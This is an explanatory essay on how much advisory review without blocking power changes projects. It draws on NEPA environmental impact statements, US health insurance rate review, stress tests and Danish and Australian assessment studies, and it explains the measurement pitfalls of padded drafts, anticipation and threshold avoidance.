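# How much advisory review without blocking power changes what gets built

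## What is advisory review, and how can its effect be measured?

Advisory review is the examination of a project by a body whose findings do not bind the people who decide on it. The reviewers read the plans, question the people who drew them up and report what they think. Examples include environmental review of public works, stress tests of banks, ethics panels for research and consultations between government departments over sensitive exports. More recently, government institutes have begun testing artificial intelligence (AI) models with the consent of the companies that develop them.

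The developer is whoever proposes and controls the project, which may be a public agency, a bank, a research team, an exporter or an AI company. An advisory reviewer lacks blocking power, the legal authority to stop a project or withhold a permission it needs. Political scientists use a related term, "veto player", which Tsebelis (1995) defined in *Decision Making in Political Systems* as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Unlike an advisory reviewer, a regulator with blocking power is a veto player for the projects it regulates.

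Licensing usually needs a statute, takes time, and lets a regulator's mistakes block good projects. Advice is cheaper and easier to ignore. It can give a government much of the benefit of licensing without most of these drawbacks, but only if it changes a good deal of what developers build.

### From private advice to a veto

Some advice is much harder to ignore than other advice. In the weakest form, the reviewer tells only the developer, so no outsider will know if the developer does nothing. Pre-release testing of an AI model, in which outsiders examine it before the public can use it, takes this form when the testers report only to the company. Publishing the advice lets outsiders see what the developer was told. Requiring the developer to reply in writing is slightly stronger, because it must give reasons that critics can challenge. A compulsory wait is stronger still, because the developer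 may not start until the review is over, whatever the reviewers conclude. The strongest form short of a veto is advice with a backstop power behind it. A backstop power is a power to block the project that someone other than the reviewer holds, or that exists under another law, and that its holder can use after the review. A court that can halt a project over a careless study has a backstop power, as does a minister who can revoke a permit after reading a critical report.

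American health insurance has several of these arrangements, because the authorities that review premium increases have different powers. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Quantifying the Effects of Health Insurance Rate Review* (2012) describes them. Some states require "prior approval", so an insurer cannot raise its price until the regulator agrees. In "file and use" states, the regulator may call an increase unreasonable but cannot stop it. Where a state had no effective programme of its own, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed increases of 10 percent or more. It had no authority to disapprove them either, but it posted its verdicts on a public website. The insurer must also submit a justification before it puts an unreasonable increase into effect, according to *Rate Review Data*, a page from CMS, the federal agency that carries out the reviews.

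US environmental law provides an example of the compulsory wait. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a full study, called an environmental impact statement (EIS), before a federal action with significant environmental effects. NEPA sets a procedure for agencies to follow but, as Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) point out in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, does not require any particular level of environmental protection. An agency that has finished its study may still choose the damaging option.

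### How a reviewer without a veto can change a decision

The simplest way advisory review can change a project is by telling the developer something new. A review may find a rare fish downstream of a proposed dam, and a developer who cares about the fish will change the plan. In Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, points out that NEPA grew partly out of a belief that agencies were unsympathetic to environmental concerns, and that an agency that does not value fish has little use for a report about them. He argues that review still has an effect because it changes who works at the agency. A dam-building agency full of civil engineers has to hire fisheries scientists to write the studies, and those scientists probably value fish and bring that view into later decisions. Biber cites research that found this happening at the Army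 Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. This kind of change is slow, so comparing one project's first and last drafts will miss it.

Developers can also change a plan before review begins because they expect a review. These changes are called anticipation. A developer may clean up the plan to have less to defend, or shrink it until no review applies. Most federal actions never go through a full EIS, and Biber, drawing on the legal scholar Brad Karkkainen, notes that agencies therefore have a strong reason to design projects, or add mitigation to them, so that they stay below the threshold for one. This can help the environment, but it can also do harm, since an agency may skip useful work, such as managing forests to reduce fire risk, to avoid the study.

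Federal rules on insurance rate increases of 10 percent or more took effect on September 1, 2011. In the 21 states (plus Washington, DC) with data for the whole year, Kaiser analysts counted 137 filings in August, against an average of 53 in the other months. The share of filings that asked for an increase of 10 percent or more fell from 33 percent before September to 18 percent afterwards, but the average request stayed at about 6 percent. Much of the insurers' response seems to have been to file early and stay under the threshold, and these figures show little sign that they asked for less overall.

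Advocates of advisory review usually say it works through publicity, and the federal insurance reviews tested publicity largely on its own. HHS reviewed 48 filings from 2011 that met the Kaiser analysts' criteria, in which 11 insurers asked for an average increase of 16 percent. HHS publicly judged 37 of them unreasonable. One insurer then withdrew one filing, and later resubmitted it at the same rate. Most of the other insurers replied that if they spent too little of their premium income on care, they would pay customers the rebates that a separate rule already required.

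That result suggests publicity had little effect, though the sample is biased against finding one. Insurers that feared public criticism could request 9.9 percent and stay out of the data, so the 48 filings came from insurers willing to risk it. California's record is more mixed. Its regulators cannot block increases either, but they press insurers to lower them. The Healthcare Value Hub's *Using Rate Review to Address Healthcare Affordability*, citing the consumer group CALPIRG, reports about $417 million in reductions from filed rates between 2011 and 2016, and four increases that insurers withdrew after regulators declared them unreasonable. Over the same years, insurers imposed other increases that regulators had declared unreasonable, affecting about 1.18 million Californians.

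Delay puts pressure on developers who are in a hurry. A month of waiting may mean more interest, idle crews, a missed building season or a head start for a rival, so a developer may concede a point it thinks is wrong because arguing would take longer. This pressure depends on how much delay hurts the developer and hardly at all on the quality of the advice, so the same review can strongly influence one company and have no effect on another.

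A developer may also accept a reviewer's suggestion because it fears a backstop power, expecting a court, a regulator or a minister to read the review and act on it. From outside, this looks the same as persuasion, and the only way to tell them apart is to compare similar reviews with and without the power behind them. State reviews of health insurance rates come close to allowing this comparison, although there the reviewing regulator itself holds the power. *States with stronger health insurance rate review authority experienced lower premiums* (Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2015) compared states over 2010 to 2013 according to their regulators' powers. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *State Approval Requirement Leads to Slower Increases in Health Insurance Rates* (2015) reports the main result: premiums rose at a rate 10 percentage points lower where regulators had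 prior approval authority. The Commonwealth Fund (2022) puts adjusted premiums at $3,489 in states that combined prior approval with rules on the share of premiums insurers must spend on care, and $3,617 in states with file-and-use rules or no review authority.

The gap of $128, about 3.5 percent, is evidence that regulators' powers matter. It cannot be attributed to blocking power alone, because the states with stronger regulators also had the spending rule. Nor does it measure the effect of advice by itself, because the comparison group combines states whose regulators could only advise with states whose regulators did nothing.

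### Fixes, redesigns, delays and abandonments

When a review changes a project, the change can take four forms. In a fix, the developer corrects a defect or adds a safeguard but builds essentially the same project. In a redesign, the developer changes a main feature, such as the size, site or method. In a delay, the developer builds the same project later. In an abandonment, the developer drops the project.

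Counting these outcomes together hides differences between them. In the 2011 data, HHS found one Arizona insurance filing unreasonable, the insurer withdrew it and resubmitted it at the same rate, and HHS found it unreasonable again. A count of withdrawals would include this filing as a success for review, although policyholders got a delay at most. A count of abandonments has the opposite problem. It misses projects that developers drop as soon as they learn that a review would apply, because no reviewer ever opens a file on them.

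People also disagree about which of the four outcomes counts as an achievement. Cashmore and colleagues list the criteria that different groups might apply to environmental assessment. A local resident might look for substantive changes in the design, or for the end of the project. A developer might look at cost, time taken and whether it got its planning consent. So a two-year delay can be cited as proof either that review is effective or that it is wasteful. Measuring the size of an outcome does not establish whether it was good, and a study that reports only a general "influence" establishes neither the outcome's size nor its value.

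### What the first draft conceals

By 2004, more than 100 countries practised environmental assessment, a form of advisory review. Cashmore and colleagues found that researchers had overwhelmingly studied whether agencies followed the procedure, and had paid far less attention to whether it achieved its purposes. Procedure is easier to check, because measuring an effect requires knowing what the developer would have done without review, which nobody can observe.

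The usual substitute is a before-and-after comparison, which treats the difference between the first proposal and the approved version as the effect of the review. In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a mining company proposes to disturb 100 acres and, after review, gets approval for a plan that disturbs 76. By this method, the effect of the review is a cut of 24 acres.

Now suppose the company only ever wanted 85 acres, but padded its first draft with 15 more because it expected reviewers to demand a cut. Without review it would have disturbed 85 acres, and with review it disturbs 76, so the true effect is 9 acres. Or suppose the company originally meant to disturb 120 acres, and its lawyers told it to trim the plan before submitting it. Without review it would have disturbed 120 acres, so the true effect is 44 acres, even though the paperwork is the same in both cases.

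| Invented case | Acres without review | Acres in first draft | Acres approved | Before-and-after cut | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded draft | 85 | 100 | 76 | 24 | 9 |
| Plan trimmed early | 120 | 100 | 76 | 24 | 44 |

The true effect of review is *N* − *F*, where *N* is what the developer would have built with no review and *F* is the final version. A before-and-after comparison measures *D* − *F*, where *D* is the first draft. Its error is the difference between *D* and *N*, which can be positive or negative, so calling a before-and-after figure "conservative" or "an upper limit" requires knowing something about how that developer writes its first drafts.

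Official statistics on insurance rate review compare the increases insurers requested with the ones that took effect. HHS (2013) reported that increases in the individual market in 2012 were about 12 percent lower than insurers had requested. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's larger sample of 798 filings under state review in 2011, the average request was 6.8 percent and the average result 5.4 percent, a difference the analysts took as a sign of review's effect. Their state figures suggest caution about that reading. In Oregon, where the law lets regulators deny a filing, insurers asked for 9.1 percent on average and got 4.6, and 29 of 36 filings were reduced or did not go through. In Virginia, none of 70 filings changed. The comparison suggests that review had a large effect in Oregon and none in Virginia, but Virginia's customers still ended the year with smaller average increases because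 their insurers had asked for only 2.9 percent. Costs may have been rising more slowly in Virginia, or Oregon's insurers may have learned to inflate their requests, and the filings alone don't show which.

Padding is hard to document because nobody who does it wants to write it down. In a letter to the Las Vegas Review-Journal about a gas company's rate request, one correspondent claimed that utilities deliberately include expenses they expect the Public Utilities Commission to strike out, and that the industry calls these "PUC throw-outs". This is only one person's claim, but anyone who regularly submits proposals to a review body would recognise the incentive it describes.

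The best remedy is to record a baseline, a dated description of what the developer intended before review, so that researchers can measure later changes against it. The date matters because a baseline that the company in the example wrote after it knew about the review would list 100 acres, like the draft. Even with a good baseline, the estimate can be wrong because plans also change for reasons unrelated to review. If the company had truly meant to disturb 120 acres but a drop in metal prices would have cut that to 110 anyway, the review accounts for 34 acres of the reduction and the price drop for the other 10.

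### Comparing with developers nobody reviewed

Economists account for changes that would have happened anyway by comparing reviewed developers with similar ones that were not reviewed. The standard method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same period. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call it arguably the most popular research design of its type in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*.

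A stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a severe hypothetical downturn or shock. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that supervisors run one on large banks but not smaller ones, and that a risk score for the large banks falls from 10 to 7 over the next year. A before-and-after comparison would put the test's effect at 3 points. But the smaller banks' score fell from 10 to 9 in the same year, so something else, perhaps a calmer economy, was making every bank safer. Subtracting that 1 point leaves an effect of 2 points.

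The subtraction is valid only if the large banks would also have improved by 1 point without a stress test. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and no data can prove it, because nobody can observe what the large banks would have done without the test. The usual threat is selection, since supervisors tend to test the banks that worry them. If shareholders were worried too, and would have forced the large banks down by 2 points anyway, the test accounts for only 1 point of the improvement. The test can also affect the comparison group. If the smaller banks became more careful because they watched the large ones go through the test, their 1-point improvement is partly due to the test, and subtracting it understates the effect.

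Anticipation is a problem here as well. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, examine what researchers mean when they assume that there is none. Researchers worry that people will act on the news that a policy is coming, but the textbook formula, read literally, means only that a future policy cannot affect the past, which is true of every policy. As an example, they cite evidence that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's expansion of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They propose treating the decision to introduce a policy and the policy itself as two separate causes, each with its own effect.

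Anticipation does not always ruin the calculation, they add. Whether it does depends on which of the two effects the researcher wants and which version of the parallel trends assumption holds. Someone deciding whether to cancel next month's advisory review, after developers have finished preparing for it, wants the effect of the review itself. Someone deciding whether to have a review system at all also wants to count the preparations, since plans that improve because developers expect a review are a benefit of the system.

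In practice, it can be impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right. Suppose the bank example had one earlier year, in which the large banks scored 11 and the smaller banks scored 10. The large banks' score then fell to 10 just as news of the test got out, while the smaller banks' score stayed the same. If the large banks were preparing for the test, its full effect is 3 points, the 2 already calculated plus the 1 that came early. If they were already improving by a point a year relative to the smaller banks for other reasons, the effect is only 1 point. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) proposes a method for such cases, in which the researcher states how large the anticipation could plausibly be, works out what that implies about the underlying trends, and reports which conclusions still hold. In the invented example, the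 researcher could conclude that the test reduced risk, but not that it reduced risk by 2 points, since neither explanation gives that figure.

All of this depends on having comparable developers whose projects were not reviewed. Where the law requires review for every project of a certain kind, there are none, so researchers use first drafts as the comparison instead.

### What acceptance rates can show

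Many review bodies report a simpler measure, the share of their recommendations that the developer accepted. British parliamentary select committees, which examine government departments but cannot compel them to act, are a well-studied case. According to the Nuffield Foundation's summary of research by Russell and Benton, the government accepted around 40 percent of the committees' recommendations and implemented a similar proportion.

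Some of this success is easy to discount. Around 40 percent of the recommendations asked for a small change or for existing policy to continue, and the small ones were more likely to succeed. A recommendation to continue existing policy can be recorded as accepted and implemented without changing anything. About a third of the calls for significant change also succeeded, which is stronger evidence. Even then, a committee may have picked a subject on which ministers were already wavering, or recommended something it had heard was in preparation.

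Acceptance rates can mislead because reviewers choose what to recommend. Suppose two panels each make 20 recommendations. One asks for clearer wording, and 18 are accepted. The other asks for expensive changes, and 5 are accepted, one of which moves a road out of a wetland. The first panel has the higher acceptance rate, 90 percent against 25, but the second had more effect on what got built. A panel whose funders judge it by its acceptance rate has a strong incentive to stop recommending changes like moving the road.

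An acceptance rate is still useful because it shows that the developer read and answered the advice. A rejection with reasons is also decent evidence that the reviewers asked for something the developer did not already want. The rate is more useful when the same panel makes the same kind of request before and after its powers change, because the panel's habits are then less likely to explain the difference. To measure the effect of each recommendation, a researcher would also need the size of the change, proof that the developer carried it out, and a recorded baseline showing that the developer had not already planned it.

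Even a complete set of such records would leave out changes made before anyone had to recommend them. The select committee researchers identified seven kinds of influence that acceptance rates don't measure. One is "generating fear", as when a department drops a bad idea because a committee might ask about it.

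## How much do projects change during environmental review?

In a US environmental review, the agency publishes a draft impact statement, a final version and a decision, often years apart, so researchers can compare the acres, wells and tons of pollution in each. As a result, there is more quantitative evidence on environmental review than on most forms of advice. But nearly all of it comes from before-and-after comparisons, which don't show what the developer would have done without review.

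### The steps of an EIS

The agency in charge first publishes a notice of intent, which describes the proposed action and invites the public to suggest alternatives and problems to study. The agency then writes a draft EIS, which must estimate the environmental effects of the proposed action, reasonable alternatives and a "no action" alternative. Members of the public, other agencies and state governments comment on the draft. The agency responds in a final EIS, allows another period for review, and then issues a record of decision announcing its choice. As Ruple and Capone point out in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, the agency can combine parts of several alternatives instead of choosing one, provided the result falls within the range it studied.

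Ruple and Tanana (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind the NEPA Review Process*, estimate that less than 1 percent of the federal actions covered by NEPA get an environmental impact statement (EIS). About 95 percent qualify for a "categorical exclusion", which exempts a class of actions from detailed study, and most of the rest get a shorter "environmental assessment". Studies of EISs therefore cover the largest and most disputed projects.

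The rules have also changed since researchers collected their data. Regulations from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality guided agencies from 1978 to 2025, according to 2026 comments by the California Attorney General and counterparts in other states. New procedures at the Departments of Energy, the Interior and Agriculture make it optional to publish a draft for comment, according to *Rolling back NEPA puts clean energy progress and public trust at risk* (2025), a critique by the Clean Air Task Force, an advocacy group. When an agency skips the draft, researchers lose the document they have used to measure change.

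In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that NEPA "does not mandate particular results", so an agency that has adequately identified and evaluated a project's harms may decide that other values outweigh them. The Forest Service had granted a permit for a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State, and opponents argued that it first needed a complete plan for reducing the damage. The Court rejected that argument and wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it meant losing the area's entire mule deer herd.

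An EIS is therefore advisory for the agency that writes it, but a private company that wants to use federal land needs the agency's permission. When an oil company proposes a new field on land run by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), for example, the EIS is advisory for the BLM, but the BLM can block the company.

### Thirteen oil and gas fields

The best-known measurements come from *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone 2016), which examined the EISs for large oil and gas developments in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming between 2004 and 2014. There were only 13, even though drilling was booming. The projects ranged from 138 to 28,200 wells.

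The projects as approved would disturb 24 percent less land than as proposed and emit 24 percent less nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Emissions of fine and coarse particles fell by about as much. Planned pipeline length fell by 2 percent, and the number of wells by less than 1 percent. Most of the reductions came between the draft and final environmental impact statements.

These figures measure change from the project as first proposed. In their later summary, Ruple and Tanana instead give the baseline as the "no action" alternative, in which existing management continues. That cannot be right for an oil field, because it would mean that approving thousands of new wells disturbed less land than approving none. The 24 percent is a cut from what the companies asked for, and the land around the approved fields still had far more roads and drilling pads than before.

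Since the number of wells hardly changed, the companies must have used almost a quarter less land per well. One way to do this is directional drilling, in which a company bores sideways underground to reach several targets from a single pad. Ruple and Tanana report that a shift towards directional drilling and shared pads cut permanent disturbance by 13 percent and temporary disturbance by 10 percent. They attribute the shift to better technology and to comments during the reviews, but conclude that NEPA's procedure can produce meaningful reductions on its own. The role of technology undercuts that conclusion, because drilling technology improved quickly in those years and a company that could save money on roads and pads had a reason to use it whether or not anyone commented.

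Still, review may have brought directional drilling to some fields sooner, which would make part of the 24 percent a real effect. *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions* (Capone and Ruple, 2017) cites a BLM document that says directional drilling can cost more than ordinary vertical wells, so companies have little incentive to adopt it without outside pressure. The paper also reports that several of the EISs added alternatives with directional drilling and shared pads because commenters had asked for them. The drafts and decisions don't show how much of the 24 percent came from review.

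Other laws could also have caused the reductions. Ruple and Tanana note that sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide, which the Clean Air Act regulates, fell by only 5 percent, while the pollutants of most local concern fell by much more. This suggests that the Clean Air Act did not cause the reductions, but the evidence is weaker because federal air-quality standards also cover nitrogen dioxide and particles.

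The statistics are fragile too. Ruple and Capone used one-tailed tests, which here test only for a reduction in harm. When harm does fall, a one-tailed test gives half the p-value of an ordinary two-tailed test. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. The falls in disturbed land and nitrogen oxides met the usual threshold of 0.05. The falls in particles, pipelines and wells met only a looser threshold of 0.10, equivalent to 0.20 on a two-tailed test. With 13 projects of such different sizes, one or two unusual fields could account for much of an average.

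### Comparing oil fields that had lighter review

All 13 projects had an EIS, so the study has no control group. Capone and Ruple's 2017 paper comes closest to providing one. In 2005, Congress created categorical exclusions for certain oil and gas wells, including new wells in fields already being developed. Capone and Ruple collected all the well approvals that the BLM's office in Buffalo, Wyoming, issued from 2011 to 2014 and compared them with the 13 EISs.

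| Level of review | Decisions | Wells | Acres disturbed per well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion for developed fields | 77 | 277 | 8.31 |
| Environmental assessment | 82 | 958 | 4.45 |
| EIS | 13 | 47,045 | 2.70 |

The gap probably understates the damage from excluded wells, because 43 percent of those approvals left out pipelines, power lines or other facilities that the wells might need later. The EIS projects had shorter or narrower roads and, compared with the excluded wells, smaller pads, but they did not fit more wells on each pad. Capone and Ruple think planning explains the difference. Companies that get approval for a few wells at a time may each build their own roads, whereas a study of the whole field lets them share roads and put storage and production equipment in one place.

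Review could plausibly work this way without persuading anyone to care more about the environment, but project size could also explain the result. A company with 3,000 wells would share roads among them under any rules, and big projects are the ones that get an EIS. The comparison also sets one Wyoming office against four states over a longer period, and a single project accounts for 60 percent of the EIS wells. The paper gives the EIS group a total of 23,430 acres, about half an acre per well, yet lists one of the group's 13 projects at 55,150 acres. The ranking of the three groups is more believable than the exact size of the differences between them, and neither isolates the effect of review.

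### Sixteen land-use plans

Ruple and Capone's other study covers cases in which the agency is itself the developer. The BLM writes long-term plans for its land that, somewhat like zoning, determine where companies may drill, ranchers may graze cattle and people may drive. Ruple and Capone examined all 16 EISs for revised plans in the same four states over the same period. In this study they did use the "no action" alternative, meaning the old plan, as the baseline, and compared it with the plan the BLM approved.

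| Average per plan | Old plan | Approved plan | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acres open to cross-country driving | 616,202 | 205,709 | 0.0026 |
| Acres open to drilling on standard terms | 567,856 | 421,125 | 0.021 |
| Acres open to drilling, but with no building on the surface | 209,533 | 359,017 | 0.019 |
| Acres closed to drilling | 171,845 | 245,063 | 0.0044 |
| Wells expected | 2,230 | 2,285 | 0.85 |
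| Jobs expected | 3,936 | 4,236 | 0.82 |

The new plans were clearly stricter. Ruple and Capone also found smaller cuts in grazing (4 percent) and in the length of roads and trails open to vehicles (9 percent), but neither was statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

The researchers tested 14 measures and disclosed that they did not correct for the number of tests. If nothing had changed, about 0.7 of the 14 would be expected to pass the significance threshold by chance. Four passed, and all four would still pass with two-tailed tests, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The evidence for any single measure is weaker. The strictest common correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would leave only the fall in cross-country driving significant, and with two-tailed tests it would leave nothing significant. The 16 plans are also not independent cases,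 because six came from Utah, where the BLM revised them all in 2008 and cut the area open to cross-country driving by at least 99 percent in each.

The 444S Foundation, the Partnership Project and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with a strong interest in NEPA's reputation, helped pay for the research. Ruple and Capone state that the funders had no part in the design, analysis or writing. They are also open about their small sample and uncorrected tests, which counts in the paper's favour.

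The baseline is a bigger problem than the funding, because the old plan is a poor stand-in for the plan the BLM would have written without an EIS. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act separately requires the BLM to revise its plans when appropriate and to involve the public. Executive orders from the 1970s had already directed it to decide which areas should be open to off-road vehicles. All 16 EISs also cited the protection of sensitive or endangered species as a reason for some of their decisions, and the Endangered Species Act would have applied anyway. The 67 percent fall in land open to cross-country driving is therefore the difference between old and new plans, and NEPA could account for a large or small share of it. Almost all of that fall was already in the drafts, before the public could comment on them.

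Ruple and Capone emphasise that the stricter plans did not reduce the expected number of wells or jobs, which they take as a sign that the plans protected the environment with little economic harm. But they also explain that existing leases keep their old terms and that companies had already leased most of the land with the best prospects. Many of the new restrictions may therefore have had little effect on drilling because they applied to land where few companies wanted to drill.

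### What changes after the public comments

Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, looked for the reasons agencies gave for changing projects, which comparing totals cannot reveal. They examined 108 EIS processes over 22 years and concluded that public comments had led to substantive changes in the decision in 62 percent of them.

Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 of the 108 cases and credited public comments in 69 of those. They changed their mitigation plans for limiting damage in 45 cases and credited comments every time. The 69 cases are 64 percent of the sample, slightly more than the 62 percent with a substantive change in the decision, so Stava and colleagues presumably judged some of the changes to alternatives too minor to count.

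The paper's abstract gives two figures for how often agencies switched to a new preferred alternative. It reports an "entirely new" preferred alternative in 11 percent of cases, and a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104 cases (20 percent). Both could be correct if the lower figure excludes switches to options already described in the draft, but the abstract doesn't explain the difference. On either figure, agencies kept their original preferred alternative in about 80 percent of cases or more.

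An agency's own explanation is better evidence of cause than a fall in acres because it connects a particular change to a particular request. But agencies have an interest in crediting comments, since they have to respond to them and look better if they appear to have listened. Comments probably did not deserve credit for the new mitigation measures in all 45 cases, and some agencies probably had second thoughts or learned something from their own engineers. The 62 percent is best read as the share of cases in which the agency made a noticeable change and said that the public had contributed.

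Not every change protects the environment. Utah's state government opposes a type of BLM conservation area called an "area of critical environmental concern", and said so in its comments on the land-use plans. These areas shrank by an average of 75,963 acres in the Utah plans, while they grew in the other three states. Ruple and Capone suspect that the BLM was responding to the state, although it often protected the same land by other means. In the plan for the Price area, for example, these areas shrank by about 52,000 acres, while the land closed to drilling, or to building for drilling, grew by 217,000. A study that counts changes after comments would count Utah's success the same way as a conservation group's.

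### Evidence that review changes little

*How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* uses a different method and reports a very different result. The researchers used text-mining software to measure how much of each EIS for water and energy projects dealt with each kind of impact. They then measured which subjects the public commented on and checked whether the final EIS gave those subjects more space. They found no substantive change in emphasis between drafts and finals, and questioned the assumption that public participation reveals new information or changes the course of action.

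The result is evidence against one hopeful account of review, in which commenters raise neglected subjects and the agency then studies them properly. It is much weaker evidence about whether the project itself changed. An agency could move a pipeline out of a wetland while devoting the same number of pages to wetlands, and the software would not detect the change. The agency could also add 40 pages about noise without reducing the project's noise.

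Hill and Ortolano concluded in 1978 that the alternatives in agencies' studies were largely cosmetic, included to satisfy the law after the agency had decided what it wanted. Their evidence comes from NEPA's first decade, when agencies were new to the law. In Stava and colleagues' data, agencies now seem to revise alternatives often but usually keep the one they preferred. Ruple and Capone found larger reductions in oil and gas projects whose EISs considered a wider range of alternatives. Real alternatives might help, but it is equally possible that agencies already open to changing a project study more versions of it.

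Researchers outside the United States have studied more directly whether review changes the final decision. Cashmore and colleagues reviewed studies from several countries and found that British developers modified their projects before or after submitting an environmental report in roughly half to two-thirds of cases. Most of the changes were what they call "fine tuning", and few affected basics such as location. They also summarise a 1997 study by Wood and Jones of 40 British projects, in which planning officers thought that only one decision to approve or refuse would have gone the other way without the assessment. In 47 percent of cases, the officers said the assessment had made no difference to that decision. In the remaining half, it had supplied useful information, including material for the conditions attached to the approval.

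These are opinions, and Cashmore and colleagues suspect that they overstate the assessments' influence. When officers told Wood and Jones that an assessment had more than a marginal influence, the officers' own reports on the project did not reflect it. The percentage of projects that changed "significantly" also depends a good deal on who grades the changes. In a 1996 comparison of 18 assessments, 75 percent of the British modifications were rated of "major significance" and most of the Spanish ones "minor", but a different research team graded each country.

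### How all these findings can be true

Suppose a company proposes a gas field with 400 wells on 2,000 acres. Local residents ask it to group the wells together, and after an EIS the agency approves 398 wells on 1,520 acres, crediting the residents' comments for the change. Ruple and Capone would record 24 percent less disturbed land and 0.5 percent fewer wells. Stava and colleagues would count this as a project that changed because of public comment. Text-mining software would find the same proportions of text on wildlife, air and water in the draft and final EIS. A planning officer would say that the agency would have approved the field anyway, and Hill and Ortolano would point out that leaving the gas in the ground was never a serious option.

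All five would be right about this invented field, but none would know how much the review had achieved, because the company might have grouped its wells anyway to save money on roads. The real studies have the same limitation, so Ruple and Capone's 24 percent measures how much these projects changed, whether or not review caused the change.

The studies agree more closely on how projects change. Developers and agencies rearrange projects, shrink their footprint and add safeguards, but seldom drop a project entirely. The same was true of the shorter assessments in Buffalo, where the BLM could refuse permits. It rejected every well a company had asked for in only one of 82 decisions over four years, though it postponed decisions on some individual wells. That record leaves out any company that expected a refusal and never applied.

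## How much of the change comes before the review, or from the courts?

Comparing a draft EIS with the final decision misses any changes the developer made before the draft, and it cannot show whether an agency that gave way to its critics was persuaded or only feared a lawsuit. Danish and Australian researchers have studied the early changes by interviewing developers, and American court records give some idea of how realistic that fear is.

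### What developers change before they apply

In *EIA as Regulation*, Christensen, Kørnøv and Nielsen (2005) drew on an evaluation that their research group carried out for the Danish environment ministry. It covered 36 projects that had gone through a full environmental impact assessment (EIA), the European equivalent of an EIS. The researchers read the files, interviewed officials, developers and consultants, and looked for changes made before the formal application, changes made during the assessment, and mitigation measures that the authorities demanded. Developers had modified about half the projects before applying. More than 90 percent changed during the assessment, mostly in minor ways.

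Christensen, Elsborg and colleagues (2003), in *Udbyttet af VVM*, the full report in Danish, list the early changes.

| Type of project | Projects | Changed before application | Most common early change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and similar | 12 | 3 | Form of the application |
| Roads, harbours and other infrastructure | 11 | 8 | Alternatives considered early |
| Livestock farms | 13 | 6 | Number of animals |

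"About half" therefore means 17 projects, and some of those changes did not benefit the environment. One industrial consultant said the application had followed the EIA rules but the project had stayed the same. Two farmers asked for more animals than they had first planned, to avoid repeating the procedure soon. Another cut the herd because there was too little land to spread the manure on, a limit that probably applied with or without an EIA.

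The biggest changes came later, during the assessment. Christensen and colleagues rated the changes at this stage as major in six of the 36 projects. Four roads got new routes, planners found a way to do without an unpopular gas store, and Billund Airport settled for one runway instead of two, which saved 350 million kroner. Most mitigation measures were add-ons that limited the damage, and few prevented it at the source.

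Industrial projects changed least. Officials explained that factories already had to meet strict environmental permits, whose requirements were known in advance, so the EIA had little to add.

These findings depend partly on people's memories, and there was no control group. Danish EIA is also more than advice, because the county normally decides whether the project goes ahead. *Theorising EIA effectiveness* (2015), a later study of the same system, suggests that review can have a stronger effect because the authority also writes the assessment and objectors have a powerful complaints system. A Danish developer who changed a plan early was preparing for a possible refusal. Still, one county approved a farm's expansion after concluding that it would cause long-term problems for the water supply of a town of 5,000 people.

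Australian developers describe similar motives. Gronow's *The Influence of EA on Proposal Planning and Design* reports interviews with about 50 officials, developers, consultants and campaigners, all of whom thought that assessment frequently or always had some influence on design. Many developers adjusted their plans before the regulator had decided what kind of assessment they needed. They wanted to look responsible, get approval faster and avoid an early verdict that the project was "clearly unacceptable". One official said developers knew that if they didn't deal with problems themselves "they may be forced to". Cost still came first, and developers were unlikely to make changes that threatened a project's viability.

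Gronow considered the formal comment stage very ineffectual because developers could no longer make big changes without severe disruption. This is hard to reconcile with the American study in which agencies credited public comments with substantive changes in 62 percent of cases. American agencies may credit comments more readily, or they may take them more seriously because commenters can sue.

Gronow's 2022 book chapter, *Influence of EIA on project planning and design*, called the overall influence "modest and highly variable". The Danish and Australian findings are reasonably consistent with each other. Developers often adjust their plans in advance, usually in small ways. In both countries they are preparing for an authority that can refuse permission, so neither study shows how much they would prepare for a reviewer who could only advise.

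### Staying below the threshold

The Danish researchers also looked at screening, the step at which officials decide whether a smaller project needs a full EIA. Out of 98 projects, 44 changed before or after the application went in. The benefit developers most often reported from these changes was avoiding the full assessment. A livestock farm automatically needed an EIA if it had more than 250 "animal units", a standard measure of herd size, and many pig farmers applied to expand to 249. But when officials told one farmer with a plan for 247 units that the location made a full EIA necessary, the farmer raised the request to 450 to get better value from the procedure.

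As Karkkainen argues, NEPA gives American agencies the same incentive. An agency that is unsure whether a project needs an EIS can write a shorter environmental assessment. If it finds no significant effects, its work under NEPA is over. If it finds some, it can promise safeguards that bring them below the threshold, which lawyers call a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact. The promise has some legal weight, because a court can review whether the safeguards reduce the harm enough.

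Suppose a highway agency plans a road that would fill 12 acres of wetland, and an EIS might take four years. To avoid one, the agency moves the road so that it fills only 2 acres, restores 10 acres elsewhere, and issues a finding of no significant impact within a year. NEPA has greatly reduced the damage to wetlands, but studies of EISs will not include the road.

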